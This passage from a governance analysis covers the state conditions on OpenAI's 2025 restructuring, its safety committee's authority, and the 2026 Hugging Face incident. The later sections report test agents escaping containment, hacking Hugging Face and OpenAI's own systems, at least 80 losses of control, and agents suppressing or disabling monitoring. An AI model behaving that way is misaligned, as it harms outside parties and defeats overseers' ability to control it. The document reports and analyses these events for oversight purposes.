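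| What investors can earn | Profits up to a cap | Ordinary shares, reportedly without a cap | Ordinary shares without a cap |
| What the nonprofit owns | A capped stake, plus all profits above the caps | Shares at an independent valuation | A large block of shares at an independent valuation |

A week later, Not For Private Gain wrote to the attorneys general again. It argued that under the old structure, the mission legally outranked every commercial interest, and the two offices could enforce that priority. The new plan had no such rule. It was also unclear whether the nonprofit could dismiss the corporation's directors.

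In a letter to Bonta dated 15 May, OpenAI answered the second objection by saying that the nonprofit would be able to remove directors "at any time, for any reason". It did not answer the first, because the directors would have to balance the mission against the interests of shareholders and others, as Delaware law requires of any public benefit corporation.

### The September letter

In the first week of September, Bonta and Jennings met OpenAI's legal team in Wilmington, Delaware, then wrote to the company's board on 5 September. By then the Raine family had sued, and the 44 attorneys general had sent their August warning.

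The two officials told OpenAI that "the recent deaths are unacceptable" and that neither the company nor the industry was where it needed to be on safety. They also reminded the board that its plan was "subject to review", according to *Too Much Chatter?* (Singer, Stempson and colleagues, 2025).

In their letter, Bonta and Jennings brought the deaths of chatbot users into a review that had been about ownership and control. MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025) quotes them as arguing that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that their offices would enforce this. The 44 attorneys general could only threaten to sue over what a chatbot had done, but Bonta and Jennings could also hold up a deal that the company badly wanted.

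Bonta sounded friendlier on 23 September, when he said he was "encouraged" after speaking with Altman and other OpenAI leaders about the Raine lawsuit and other reports of harm to children. He thought the company was working urgently to change ChatGPT, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). OpenAI launched parental controls six days later.

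### Moelis and the agreements of October

Jennings had hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company to help with her review. Her office said only that Moelis was an independent financial adviser that would help "fully analyze the proposed transaction". Since one of Jennings's aims was fair financial treatment for the nonprofit, Moelis presumably had to judge whether the nonprofit's new shares were worth what it was giving up.

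The nonprofit was giving up its right to all profits above the caps, which was hard to value. That right would be worth nothing if OpenAI never reached the caps, and an enormous amount if AGI made the company as rich as some investors hoped. Outsiders couldn't check an estimate of its value because OpenAI had not disclosed the details of the caps.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion, and the right to more if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. In January 2025 the press had reported a stake of about $30 billion, or roughly 9% to 19% of the company, depending on the valuation. By October OpenAI was worth about $500 billion, so the same percentages would have been worth $45 billion to $95 billion. Growth in the company's value therefore explains much of the increase, but not all. The states may have won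 the rest for the Foundation, though OpenAI was also negotiating with Microsoft, which received 27%.

OpenAI gave California formal notice of the transaction on 10 and 13 October. Bonta's office signed the California memorandum on 27 October and promised not to object, provided that OpenAI had given it accurate information and left out nothing important. The next day, Jennings announced the Delaware statement, whose conditions included keeping the Safety and Security Committee under the Foundation, and OpenAI completed the recapitalization.

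Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, called it a "hastily arranged deal" and promised to fight on, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). Delaware had been examining the restructuring for more than a year, although two weeks looks short for reviewing the final terms. In March 2025 the federal judge in Musk's lawsuit had refused to block the restructuring while the case was pending, but she offered an early trial on the main claims. By the time evidence from the case became public in May 2026, the new structure had been in place for six months.

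### Did the attorneys general cause the retreat?

OpenAI gave the two offices some of the credit for its reversal. In a message to employees that OpenAI (2025) published at the time, Altman said the company had decided that the nonprofit would keep control after hearing from civic leaders and holding discussions with both attorneys general. Delaware's account goes further and attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Both sides had an interest in crediting the attorneys general, since OpenAI still needed their goodwill in May and elected officials have reason to claim a victory.

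The reversal has other possible explanations. The judge in Musk's case had offered him an early trial, so OpenAI faced a legal risk unrelated to the states. Musk's bid may also have made nonprofit control more attractive to the company. In February 2025, three months before the reversal, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special powers for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover. If the report was correct, OpenAI was already thinking about keeping some nonprofit control to protect itself from Musk.

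Keeping the nonprofit in control also meant that OpenAI did not have to pay for that control. A buyer normally pays extra for control of a company, and Musk had just made a very large offer. In May, OpenAI argued to Bonta that the bid was irrelevant because control was not changing hands. But the price would have worried OpenAI only if someone could make it pay, and the attorneys general were best placed to do that, so this explanation depends partly on their power.

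Pressure from investors does not explain the reversal well, since they had been pushing OpenAI to become a more conventional company. But they still got the ordinary shares they wanted, which were the main thing OpenAI had promised them. This helps explain why OpenAI was able to make concessions on control.

Public criticism had less influence on its own. Public Citizen had made its case for a year, but OpenAI still announced its first plan. The critics could not easily sue on humanity's behalf, so they wrote to officials who could. The critics probably made it harder for those officials to accept small concessions, and Altman's mention of civic leaders suggests that OpenAI noticed them.

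Without the attorneys general, OpenAI might still have given the nonprofit some special voting rights to keep Musk out, but it seems much less likely that the company would have dropped the central feature of a plan it had announced only four months earlier. The two offices were probably necessary for that change, though Musk's lawsuit and the campaign also helped.

Their influence is easier to see in what changed after May. Under the plan in OpenAI's letter of 15 May, the corporation's directors would still balance the mission against shareholders' interests in every decision. By October, the directors had to consider only the mission when deciding questions of safety and security. Investors had no obvious reason to ask for that, and Musk wanted to stop the deal, not improve it. Not For Private Gain had asked for something broader, but it had no power to withhold consent. In *Built to benefit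 everyone*, OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor (2025), acknowledged that the company had made "several changes" because of its talks with the two offices, and the safety and security rule was very likely one of them.

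## What authority did the conditions give OpenAI's safety committee?

The conditions let OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee stop the company from releasing a model, even one that passes OpenAI's own safety thresholds. They also kept the committee in the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the business. The committee's authority over training and internal testing is less certain, because OpenAI has not published the contract that defines it.

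### A few part-time directors

The committee consists of directors from the Foundation's board. The board set out the committee's authority on 15 September 2024 in a written consent, a resolution that directors sign without meeting. Three months later, OpenAI announced its first restructuring plan, which did not mention any role for the nonprofit in AI safety. Under clause 11 of the California memorandum, the committee "has and will continue to have" the power to halt releases, so the attorneys general made an existing power harder to take away.

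Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. After the deal it had four part-time volunteer members and no permanent staff, according to *OpenAI*, 80,000 Hours' interview with Tyler Whitmer of the Not For Private Gain coalition. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) still found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help oversee the business. A few part-time directors can hardly check the work of thousands of employees, so they depend heavily on what those employees tell them.

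That month the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano to its board. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. He also advises the US government centre that evaluates frontier models, but will now stay out of all its model evaluations and anything related to OpenAI. The day after his appointment, he warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" and said that neither OpenAI nor the industry in general was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level (Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). Given these public warnings, he seems unlikely to approve whatever he is shown, though he is only one member.

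### The clauses on safety

Clause 8 requires the directors of OpenAI Group, the business, to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and not shareholders' financial interests. The rule is in the company's certificate of incorporation, so it binds directors who had no part in the memorandum.

Suppose two more months of testing would cost OpenAI $1 billion in sales. In an ordinary business decision, the directors could weigh that money against the benefits of the tests, but because this decision concerns safety, they have to ignore the money. They can still disagree about what the mission requires. A director could argue in good faith that a model that helps doctors should come out sooner because it would benefit humanity.

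Clause 9 keeps the committee in the Foundation and preserves its authority to oversee and review safety practices in "model development and deployment". It also requires the Foundation and OpenAI Group to sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety and security. The contract is necessary because the two are separate legal entities, so a committee of one does not automatically have power over the other's managers. "Effective" could mean a formal veto, or only that managers do not go ahead without the committee's agreement. The right must also match the practice before the recapitalization, which outsiders cannot check.

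Under clause 10, the committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board and not on OpenAI Group's. He may attend all of OpenAI Group's board and committee meetings, though OpenAI's *Our structure* states that he has no vote there. He receives everything the directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about AI safety and security. The clause does not require managers who keep an incident from the board to tell the chair about it.

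Clause 13 partly fills the gap. The business must provide staff, research and access to its models, free of charge, when the Foundation reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could ask for engineers to repeat a safety test, for example, but in a dispute it would need the full board's support.

The committee's most important power, in clause 11, is to require measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee could therefore demand further tests or a smaller launch instead of simply approving or blocking a model.

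Clause 12's promise on teenagers is much weaker. OpenAI "will continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers and others, but the clause sets no standard for how well those measures must work. OpenAI had launched parental controls four weeks earlier and could argue that keeping them was enough. If it dropped its protections altogether, California could at least say that it had broken its promise.

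### What the attorneys general can check

Clause 18 requires senior staff from the business to be available to meet California's office every quarter, and more often if needed. Members of the Foundation board's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI has to help set the agenda and provide timely information about its operations. But no member of the Safety and Security Committee has to attend, so California could go through a year of meetings without hearing from Kolter unless it asked for him or used its separate power to demand testimony from charities.

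Clause 19 gives California 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to certain changes:

- a change in who controls OpenAI Group;
- a change to the company's mission;
- an amendment that takes away the Foundation's sole right to appoint the company's directors, or materially weakens its other special rights;
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

A notice that lacks the required information does not count as filed, so it does not start the three-week notice period. That period is long enough to ask a judge for an injunction. Clause 20 lets the attorney general hire outside experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review these transactions, so California could not use it to bill OpenAI for an independent test of a model.

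The memorandum is an agreement, not a court order like a consent decree. If OpenAI broke it, California would have to bring the dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco under clause 24 before it could ask a judge to hold the company in contempt. The memorandum sets no fines. Under clause 27, OpenAI cannot withdraw unless the attorney general agrees in writing, but a future attorney general could agree to end the arrangement without getting a judge's approval or announcing it.

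California also kept its other legal powers, and its Attorney General's November 2026 lawsuit, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, is based on them.

### The Delaware statement

Jennings set nearly the same conditions for Delaware. The table uses the paragraph numbers that Not For Private Gain matched to California's clauses.

| Term | California memorandum | Delaware statement |
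|---|---|---|
| Directors consider only the mission on safety | Clause 8 | Paragraph 6 |
| Committee stays in the Foundation, with an approval right | Clause 9 | Paragraph 7 |
| Chair stays off OpenAI Group's board | Clause 10 | Paragraph 8 |
| Committee can halt a release | Clause 11 | Paragraph 9 |
| Measures to protect teenagers and others | Clause 12 | Paragraph 10 |
| Regular meetings | Clause 18 | Paragraph 16 |
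| 21 days' notice of major changes | Clause 19, including a headquarters move | Paragraph 17, without the headquarters move |
| Outside experts at the Foundation's expense | Clause 20 | Paragraph 18 |
| Headquarters stay in California | Clause 1 | No equivalent |

The duplication is useful because one office could still act if the other lost interest or agreed to relax its terms. Delaware is also the natural place to argue about directors' duties, since both the Foundation and OpenAI Group are Delaware corporations. Jennings said shortly after the deal that her office was "not shy" about going to court.

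### If the committee wants to stop a model

OpenAI uses a policy called the Preparedness Framework to decide when a model is safe to release. The Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of staff, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold for dangerous capabilities and whether the safeguards are sufficient. A new model could stay below every threshold, so that the policy permits its release, while the safety committee thinks the tests were too easy.

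Clause 11 gives the power to order a halt to the committee, so Kolter cannot do it alone. The number of members who would have to agree is not public. OpenAI Group's directors could not justify an early release by citing lost sales. If OpenAI Group released the model anyway, the Foundation could sue it for breaking their contract, or dismiss its directors and appoint new ones. Either step would probably need a decision by the Foundation's full board.

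That board could presumably also replace the committee's members, since boards normally choose their own committees and the memorandum has no rule against it. When the deal closed, eight of the Foundation's nine directors also sat on OpenAI Group's board. A year later, nine of 11 did, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of how well OpenAI had kept to its terms. Most of the directors who could remove committee members after they stopped a product were therefore also responsible for the business.

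The Foundation's board would find it difficult to replace the committee, for two reasons. First, the chair must be a Foundation director who does not sit on OpenAI Group's board, and when the deal closed, Kolter was the only one. To replace him, the Foundation would have had to recruit someone or move a director off the Group's board. Since September 2026 it could also choose Christiano, who is unlikely to be a more compliant chair. Second, the Foundation's directors owe their loyalty to the mission, and either attorney general could sue them for breaching that duty if they replaced the committee to let a profitable launch go ahead.

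But the attorney general would have to find out first. California's rights to information depend on what OpenAI did:

- **The committee halts the release.** OpenAI does not have to report it. California might hear about it at the next quarterly meeting, up to three months later.
- **The board replaces members of the committee.** OpenAI does not have to report this either, because the duty to give notice concerns the committee's authority and not its membership.
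- **The board reduces the committee's authority.** OpenAI must give California advance notice of any material change, but clause 11 sets no minimum number of days.
- **The Foundation and the business amend their contract.** OpenAI must promptly send California any material amendment, possibly after it has taken effect.

The company must also report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, but no clause requires it to mention halted releases. The attorneys general are therefore well placed to challenge a formal change to OpenAI's structure, but they would struggle to notice if the committee were quietly overruled. Without changing the memorandum, they could make this easier to detect by asking at every quarterly meeting what the committee had blocked, delayed or approved with reservations.

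### The limits of the wording

The committee clearly has the right to halt a "release", but a model can do damage before release. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents attacked another company during internal testing. Whether the committee can stop a training run or an internal test depends on how one reads the two clauses together.

On a broad reading, clause 9 lets the committee pause a training run, because a pause is a measure to reduce risk and the clause explicitly covers the development of models as well as their deployment. On a narrow reading, the phrase "up to and including" makes halting a release the most drastic step the committee can take, and it can only oversee and review training. Although a lawyer for OpenAI could defend the narrow reading, the broad one seems better, because a committee that had to let a dangerous test continue would not have much of an approval right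 over development.

The contract might settle the question, but according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had not published it or the 2024 written consent by September 2026. Neither appears to have come out since. California should have the contract, because clause 9 required OpenAI to provide it promptly. The public also cannot confirm that the approval right is still in place.

The memorandum also does not define "safety and security". Releasing a model that could help someone build a weapon obviously qualifies, but it is less clear whether a military contract or cuts to a team that tests models would. Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule does not explicitly cover lobbying, where OpenAI's commercial interests might also conflict with its mission. However, the committee has some control over the definition because Clause 8 covers all actions and decisions that its members take in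 that role. OpenAI Group's directors could therefore not easily treat something as ordinary business once the committee had acted on it.

OpenAI must give California notice of changes to the committee's authority but does not need its consent. If OpenAI removed the committee's power to halt releases, California could argue that the company had broken clauses 9 and 11, which promise that the committee will have such powers and set no end date. OpenAI could reply that a duty to give notice of changes implies a right to make them. California would probably have the better argument if OpenAI abolished the power entirely, but its argument would be weaker against a series of small restrictions.

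The Foundation controls the business only while it holds its special Class N shares, which carry the right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. While it holds them, the company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its main assets or create other shares that can vote on directors. But the Foundation's board can give up the shares. That would probably count as a change of control, so California would get 21 days' notice and could go to court, but it has no veto. The board may face that decision soon, because Altman said on the day of the deal that a stock market listing was "the most likely path".

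Other shareholders already have some power over the directors. Only the Foundation can appoint directors, but a two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove them, up to a third of the board in any 12 months. When the deal closed, it would have been difficult to win such a vote against the Foundation, which held 26% of the ordinary shares while others held 74%. If each share carries one vote, about 90% of the other shares would have had to support removal (66.7 ÷ 74 = 0.90). Microsoft held about 27%, so the other shareholders could not have outvoted the Foundation without it. Removal becomes easier if OpenAI issues new shares and the Foundation's percentage falls.

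### How people judged the terms

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, the consumer group that had wanted the nonprofit dissolved, called the nonprofit's control "illusory," saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. He compared the new Foundation to a corporate foundation that serves its company's interests, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*.

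His objection concerns the wording less than OpenAI's record, which supported him at the time. The board's best-known attempt to use its control, dismissing Altman in 2023, had failed within days. Evidence since then is somewhat better. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed and had caused other delays by requesting more information. But OpenAI has not disclosed when or why, so the delays could have been serious interventions or a few extra days of paperwork.

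The Not For Private Gain coalition considered the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but a "substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan. It thought the committee's approval right was the most important gain, provided the committee got enough staff and money to use it. The coalition also expected the attorneys general to supervise OpenAI more actively than before, although their legal authority had narrowed, because they now had specific promises to check and regular meetings at which to check them.

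The coalition's main worry was that almost the same people sat on both boards. A director who approves a launch for the business may find it hard to then oppose it on behalf of the charity. To address this, the memorandum provides for annual training on the two sets of duties, given by OpenAI Group's own compliance officer and outside lawyers. The coalition also warned that the Foundation's right to extra shares if the company grows fast enough could tempt its directors to prefer speed to caution. Those directors include the committee's members. Clause 8's instruction to disregard money applies only to OpenAI Group's board, although the Foundation's directors have their own duty to the mission.

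Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* also questions the directors' independence. Most of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies. Of the eight directors at the time, Altman was an employee, and three others ran businesses that were OpenAI's customers or stood to gain from its growth. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, was more optimistic. He thought the outcome was better than he had expected, and that the Foundation directors' duty to the mission, which the attorneys general can enforce, reduced the problem.

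People also disagreed about whether the OpenAI Charter is still binding. In it, the company promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. Clause 4 requires the company to publish the Charter and describes it as the principles the company will use to pursue its mission. Not For Private Gain welcomed the clause but acknowledged that the commitment would have to be in OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation to bind the company legally, and it is not there. 80,000 Hours therefore went too far when it described the commitment as still binding.

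OpenAI says the overlap between the boards avoids "fragmented governance" and claims to have the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. In the Delaware Department of Justice's announcement, Jennings made the narrower claim that OpenAI had committed to a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security". Bonta promised to keep "a close eye" on the company.

The two offices have a good case when the result is compared with the December 2024 plan, but a weaker one when it is compared with the 2019 structure, under which the mission came first in every decision. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* found the new arrangement largely consistent with the status quo in many ways. That is roughly true of the committee, which kept the powers it already had, though OpenAI must now explain itself to two states if it takes those powers away.

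## What did the conditions do when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face?

The conditions did not stop OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face in July 2026. The Safety and Security Committee's only publicly documented role was to oversee the review afterwards. California investigated and sued using powers it would have had without the 2025 agreement. Delaware also opened an investigation, but it is unclear whether it asked about OpenAI's commitments.

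### The attack

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models when agents running on them escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company attributed most of this to an unreleased research model and acknowledged that the models were running with reduced safeguards.

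California alleges that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

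On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents under test, but on-call staff investigated and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Stopping it might have prevented the attack, or might only have postponed it if OpenAI had restarted the evaluation without finding the weaknesses in the test environment.

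### What the committee could have done beforehand

When the restructuring deal was announced, Robert Bartlett of Stanford Law School thought it envisioned a "pretty active role" for the committee, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). But there is no public evidence that the committee heard about the June alert before the attack, and the conditions did not require anyone to tell it. Under the California memorandum, its chair, Zico Kolter, automatically receives only the safety information that reaches OpenAI Group's directors, so he may never learn of a matter that on-call staff settle themselves.

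The committee's clearest power, to halt a release, could not have prevented the attack either, because OpenAI had not released the research model and the agents attacked during a test. To prevent it, the committee would have had to use its less certain authority over model development, for example by reviewing how OpenAI contained models with advanced hacking skills and insisting on better safeguards.

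At least one such safeguard already existed. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concluded that the guardrails the company uses on models available to customers would have detected the incident as unsafe. That conclusion suits OpenAI because it reassures customers, but it also means the company had a relevant safeguard and was apparently not using it where it tested some of its most dangerous models.

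A few part-time directors without permanent staff could easily have missed this. If they never asked about the test environment, the committee probably needs more staff. If they objected and managers went ahead anyway, the approval right in clause 9 failed. OpenAI does not appear to have published anything that shows which happened.

METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published an analysis on the same day as OpenAI's own report, but it does not settle the question either. OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Ten days before that period began, staff had decided to let the evaluation continue.

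### The review, the training pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

When OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, it wrote that it was conducting a review with external advisers and "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee" (OpenAI, 2026). A spokesperson repeated this three days later, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI did not explain in either statement what the oversight involved. The committee may have questioned staff and chosen what to investigate, or done little more than read a draft of the report.

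In August OpenAI took the kind of step a strong safety committee might order. It announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the new security standards caused significant costs and research delays.

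OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for concern: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI does not appear to have attributed the pause to the committee. Its willingness to bear the cost is consistent with clause 8, which tells OpenAI Group's directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests in safety decisions. But OpenAI had just attacked another company by accident, so it had plenty of other reasons to stop and check its systems.

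OpenAI now also requires its safety, security and research teams to look at any alert in which monitoring software detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. It expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this rule had applied in June, staff would have had less freedom to let the evaluation continue. But the rule still leaves the decision with employees, and OpenAI has not publicly given the committee a part in it.

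In late September OpenAI decided not to release a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. This decision looks more like a use of clause 11 than any other in 2026, but it is not publicly known whether the committee made it, advised on it or only heard about it. The wording suggests the model failed a standard the company already applied. If so, OpenAI would not have needed the committee's special power to stop the release.

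Kolter testified in May, before the attack, that the committee had twice formally asked for delays. OpenAI has published no comparable account of the committee's decisions since then. The committee may have been active in private, but outsiders can't tell whether it was responsible for the pause or the cancelled release.

### California's investigation

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in early September. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. Alabama, which had no agreement with OpenAI, had already issued a subpoena, announced on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026).

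Bonta served his own investigative subpoena around 1 October, though the Los Angeles Times dates it to September. It covered the Hugging Face attack and, more broadly, cybersecurity incidents and risks involving OpenAI and its models. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), he argued that developers have a legal responsibility to prevent their models from carrying out cyberattacks, both during testing and after release. This is broader than clause 11 of the memorandum, which mentions only halting releases.

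California and OpenAI disagree about how much the company cooperated. California complained that OpenAI had answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI denied stonewalling and said it had briefed Bonta's office multiple times, according to Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026). Both accounts could be true, because a company can hold many briefings and still withhold its internal documents. The documents are usually more useful to an investigator, since the company decides what goes into a briefing.

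### What California alleges

Bonta sued in San Francisco on 16 November, less than seven weeks after the subpoena. It was the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. He could have asked a judge to enforce the subpoena and waited for better answers, but suing let him demand evidence under a court's supervision and seek a change in OpenAI's conduct at the same time.

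The complaint makes two claims, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). One rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict controls and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. If OpenAI made that assurance, the alert of 27 June could be damaging evidence, because staff saw a sign of trouble and let the test continue.

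The state's other claim is public nuisance. Opioid makers could argue that nuisance law does not cover the sale of a lawful product, but California's claim is about how OpenAI ran its own tests. The harder question may be how many people the attack affected, because a public nuisance in California must affect a community or a considerable number of people, and the best-known victim is one company. The state argues that OpenAI disrupted local organisations and services, and that the value of such unsafe tests does not justify the danger to companies, public bodies and people online. The judge may therefore have to decide how much a risk of future harm counts.

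Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable". His best evidence may be that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that California accuses OpenAI of continuing to test increasingly powerful models despite evidence that its security measures could not reliably contain them. To show that OpenAI should have foreseen the July attack, the state will need to establish when the company learned of the earlier incidents, since it may have discovered some of them only after the attack.

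### At least 80 incidents

According to California, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. Bonta's office describes the Hugging Face attack as one of at least 80 cyber incidents, while Grande (2026) writes in Law360 that there were at least 80 others. IBTimes UK points out that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

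The number alone is hard to interpret because OpenAI has not made public how many tests of this kind it ran. It would be alarming if the total were a few hundred, and less so if it were millions. Severity matters too, and OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. California says it cannot judge the full extent of the problem because the company has not answered its detailed questions.

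Using a company's own count against it could also discourage honesty. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents and promised to lean towards transparency even when an incident's significance was uncertain. Another company might see the lawsuit and search less thoroughly or report less. California can reply that it is also suing over what OpenAI concealed, so staying silent would not have protected the company either.

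The complaint also cites two of OpenAI's more recent disclosures. In early October, the company reported that agents deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This is also a problem for the safety committee, because its members depend on what staff report, and staff cannot report incidents that the monitoring missed.

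### What California wants from the court

California wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop breaking the law and to test and develop its models safely. It also seeks the return of money gained through unfair competition, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The named defendants are OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of them, the penalty would be 80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. Counting each misled consumer as a violation would make the penalty much larger.

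The court order is therefore likely to matter more than the penalties. Stanford professor Daniel Ho told Myrow that a judge could require better monitoring of agents and other safeguards. Unlike the memorandum, such an order would expose OpenAI to contempt of court if it disobeyed. An order could also cover testing, where the committee's authority is least clear.

Both of California's claims against OpenAI rest on general state law, not on a breach of the 2025 memorandum, and the fuller press accounts of the complaint do not mention the agreement. The memorandum would have been a weak basis for this case because it sets no fines, and its clauses on the committee cover who can make safety decisions, not how safe a test has to be. OpenAI could therefore lose control of hundreds of agents without necessarily breaking any of those clauses, as long as the committee kept its powers and Kolter received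 the information due to him.

Clause 18 looks more useful to the state. It requires OpenAI to provide timely information about its operations for its regular meetings with Bonta's staff. If OpenAI knew of serious incidents in June and didn't mention them at those meetings, California might argue that it had violated the clause. But Bonta has not publicly made that accusation, and neither side has disclosed what they discussed.

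California is also suing the Foundation, the charity whose committee was supposed to oversee OpenAI's safety. The state now alleges that the Foundation shares responsibility for what the business did.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards.

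He is right that the problem is not unique to OpenAI. According to Reuters, other AI companies have disclosed agents breaking out of their controls, often weeks or months later, and in some cases only after independent researchers found out. In September, Bonta told TheWrap that his office was also examining OpenAI's rival Anthropic, though it had not sued Anthropic by the time it sued OpenAI.

The reply is weak as a legal defence, because competitors' similar problems do not excuse a company that misled the public about its testing. It may even help California, because if every major lab had identified the danger before July, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack. The reply is stronger as a point about policy. A court order against OpenAI would not bind other companies, so they could continue to test in ways that OpenAI no longer could.

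No court had ruled on the allegations as of mid-November.

### Delaware's subpoena

Delaware's Department of Justice, led by Attorney General Kathleen Jennings, also served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, Baker (2026) reported on 2 November in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. Jennings's office had agreed a year earlier not to object to the restructuring.

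It is unclear whether the subpoena covers the 2025 commitments. Delaware is well placed to ask about them because its law governs the directors' duties. Jennings could ask when the committee learned of the June alert and whether directors had approved testing with reduced safeguards. She could also request the contract that defines the committee's approval right, if her office does not already have it. If the subpoena covers only the attack, Delaware will learn much the same as states with no OpenAI agreement.

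### A second independent director and a share sale

The conditions also gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to appoint a second director to the Foundation's board who did not sit on OpenAI Group's board. It appears to have met this deadline by appointing Paul Christiano in September. His appointment is the clearest change to OpenAI's governance that the conditions required that year, though the attack may have influenced OpenAI's choice of someone so publicly worried about losing control of AI.

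OpenAI confidentially filed paperwork with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in early June as part of its plan to sell shares to the public, according to *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026). California is entitled to 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or to certain changes in its special rights. A stock market listing does not necessarily involve either, so the filing alone probably did not require notice.

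Neither OpenAI nor Bonta appears to have announced any such notice. That is weak evidence that none was given, because the memorandum does not require a public announcement. In May 2026, a coalition that included the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, asked Bonta to evaluate whether the Foundation's governance and its adherence to the memorandum provided enough independent oversight. It also wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before the sale. Bonta does not appear to have published either. An evaluation that summer might have examined how the committee supervised dangerous tests, though it could easily have come too late to affect the July test.

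### Did the conditions make a difference?

The conditions did not prevent the attack, and there is no public evidence that they prevented anything else in 2026. The training pause and the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra may have prevented other incidents, but OpenAI has not shown that the committee was responsible for either. Other companies' agents also broke out, but that does not show that the committee was useless, because nobody knows how many incidents OpenAI would have had without it.

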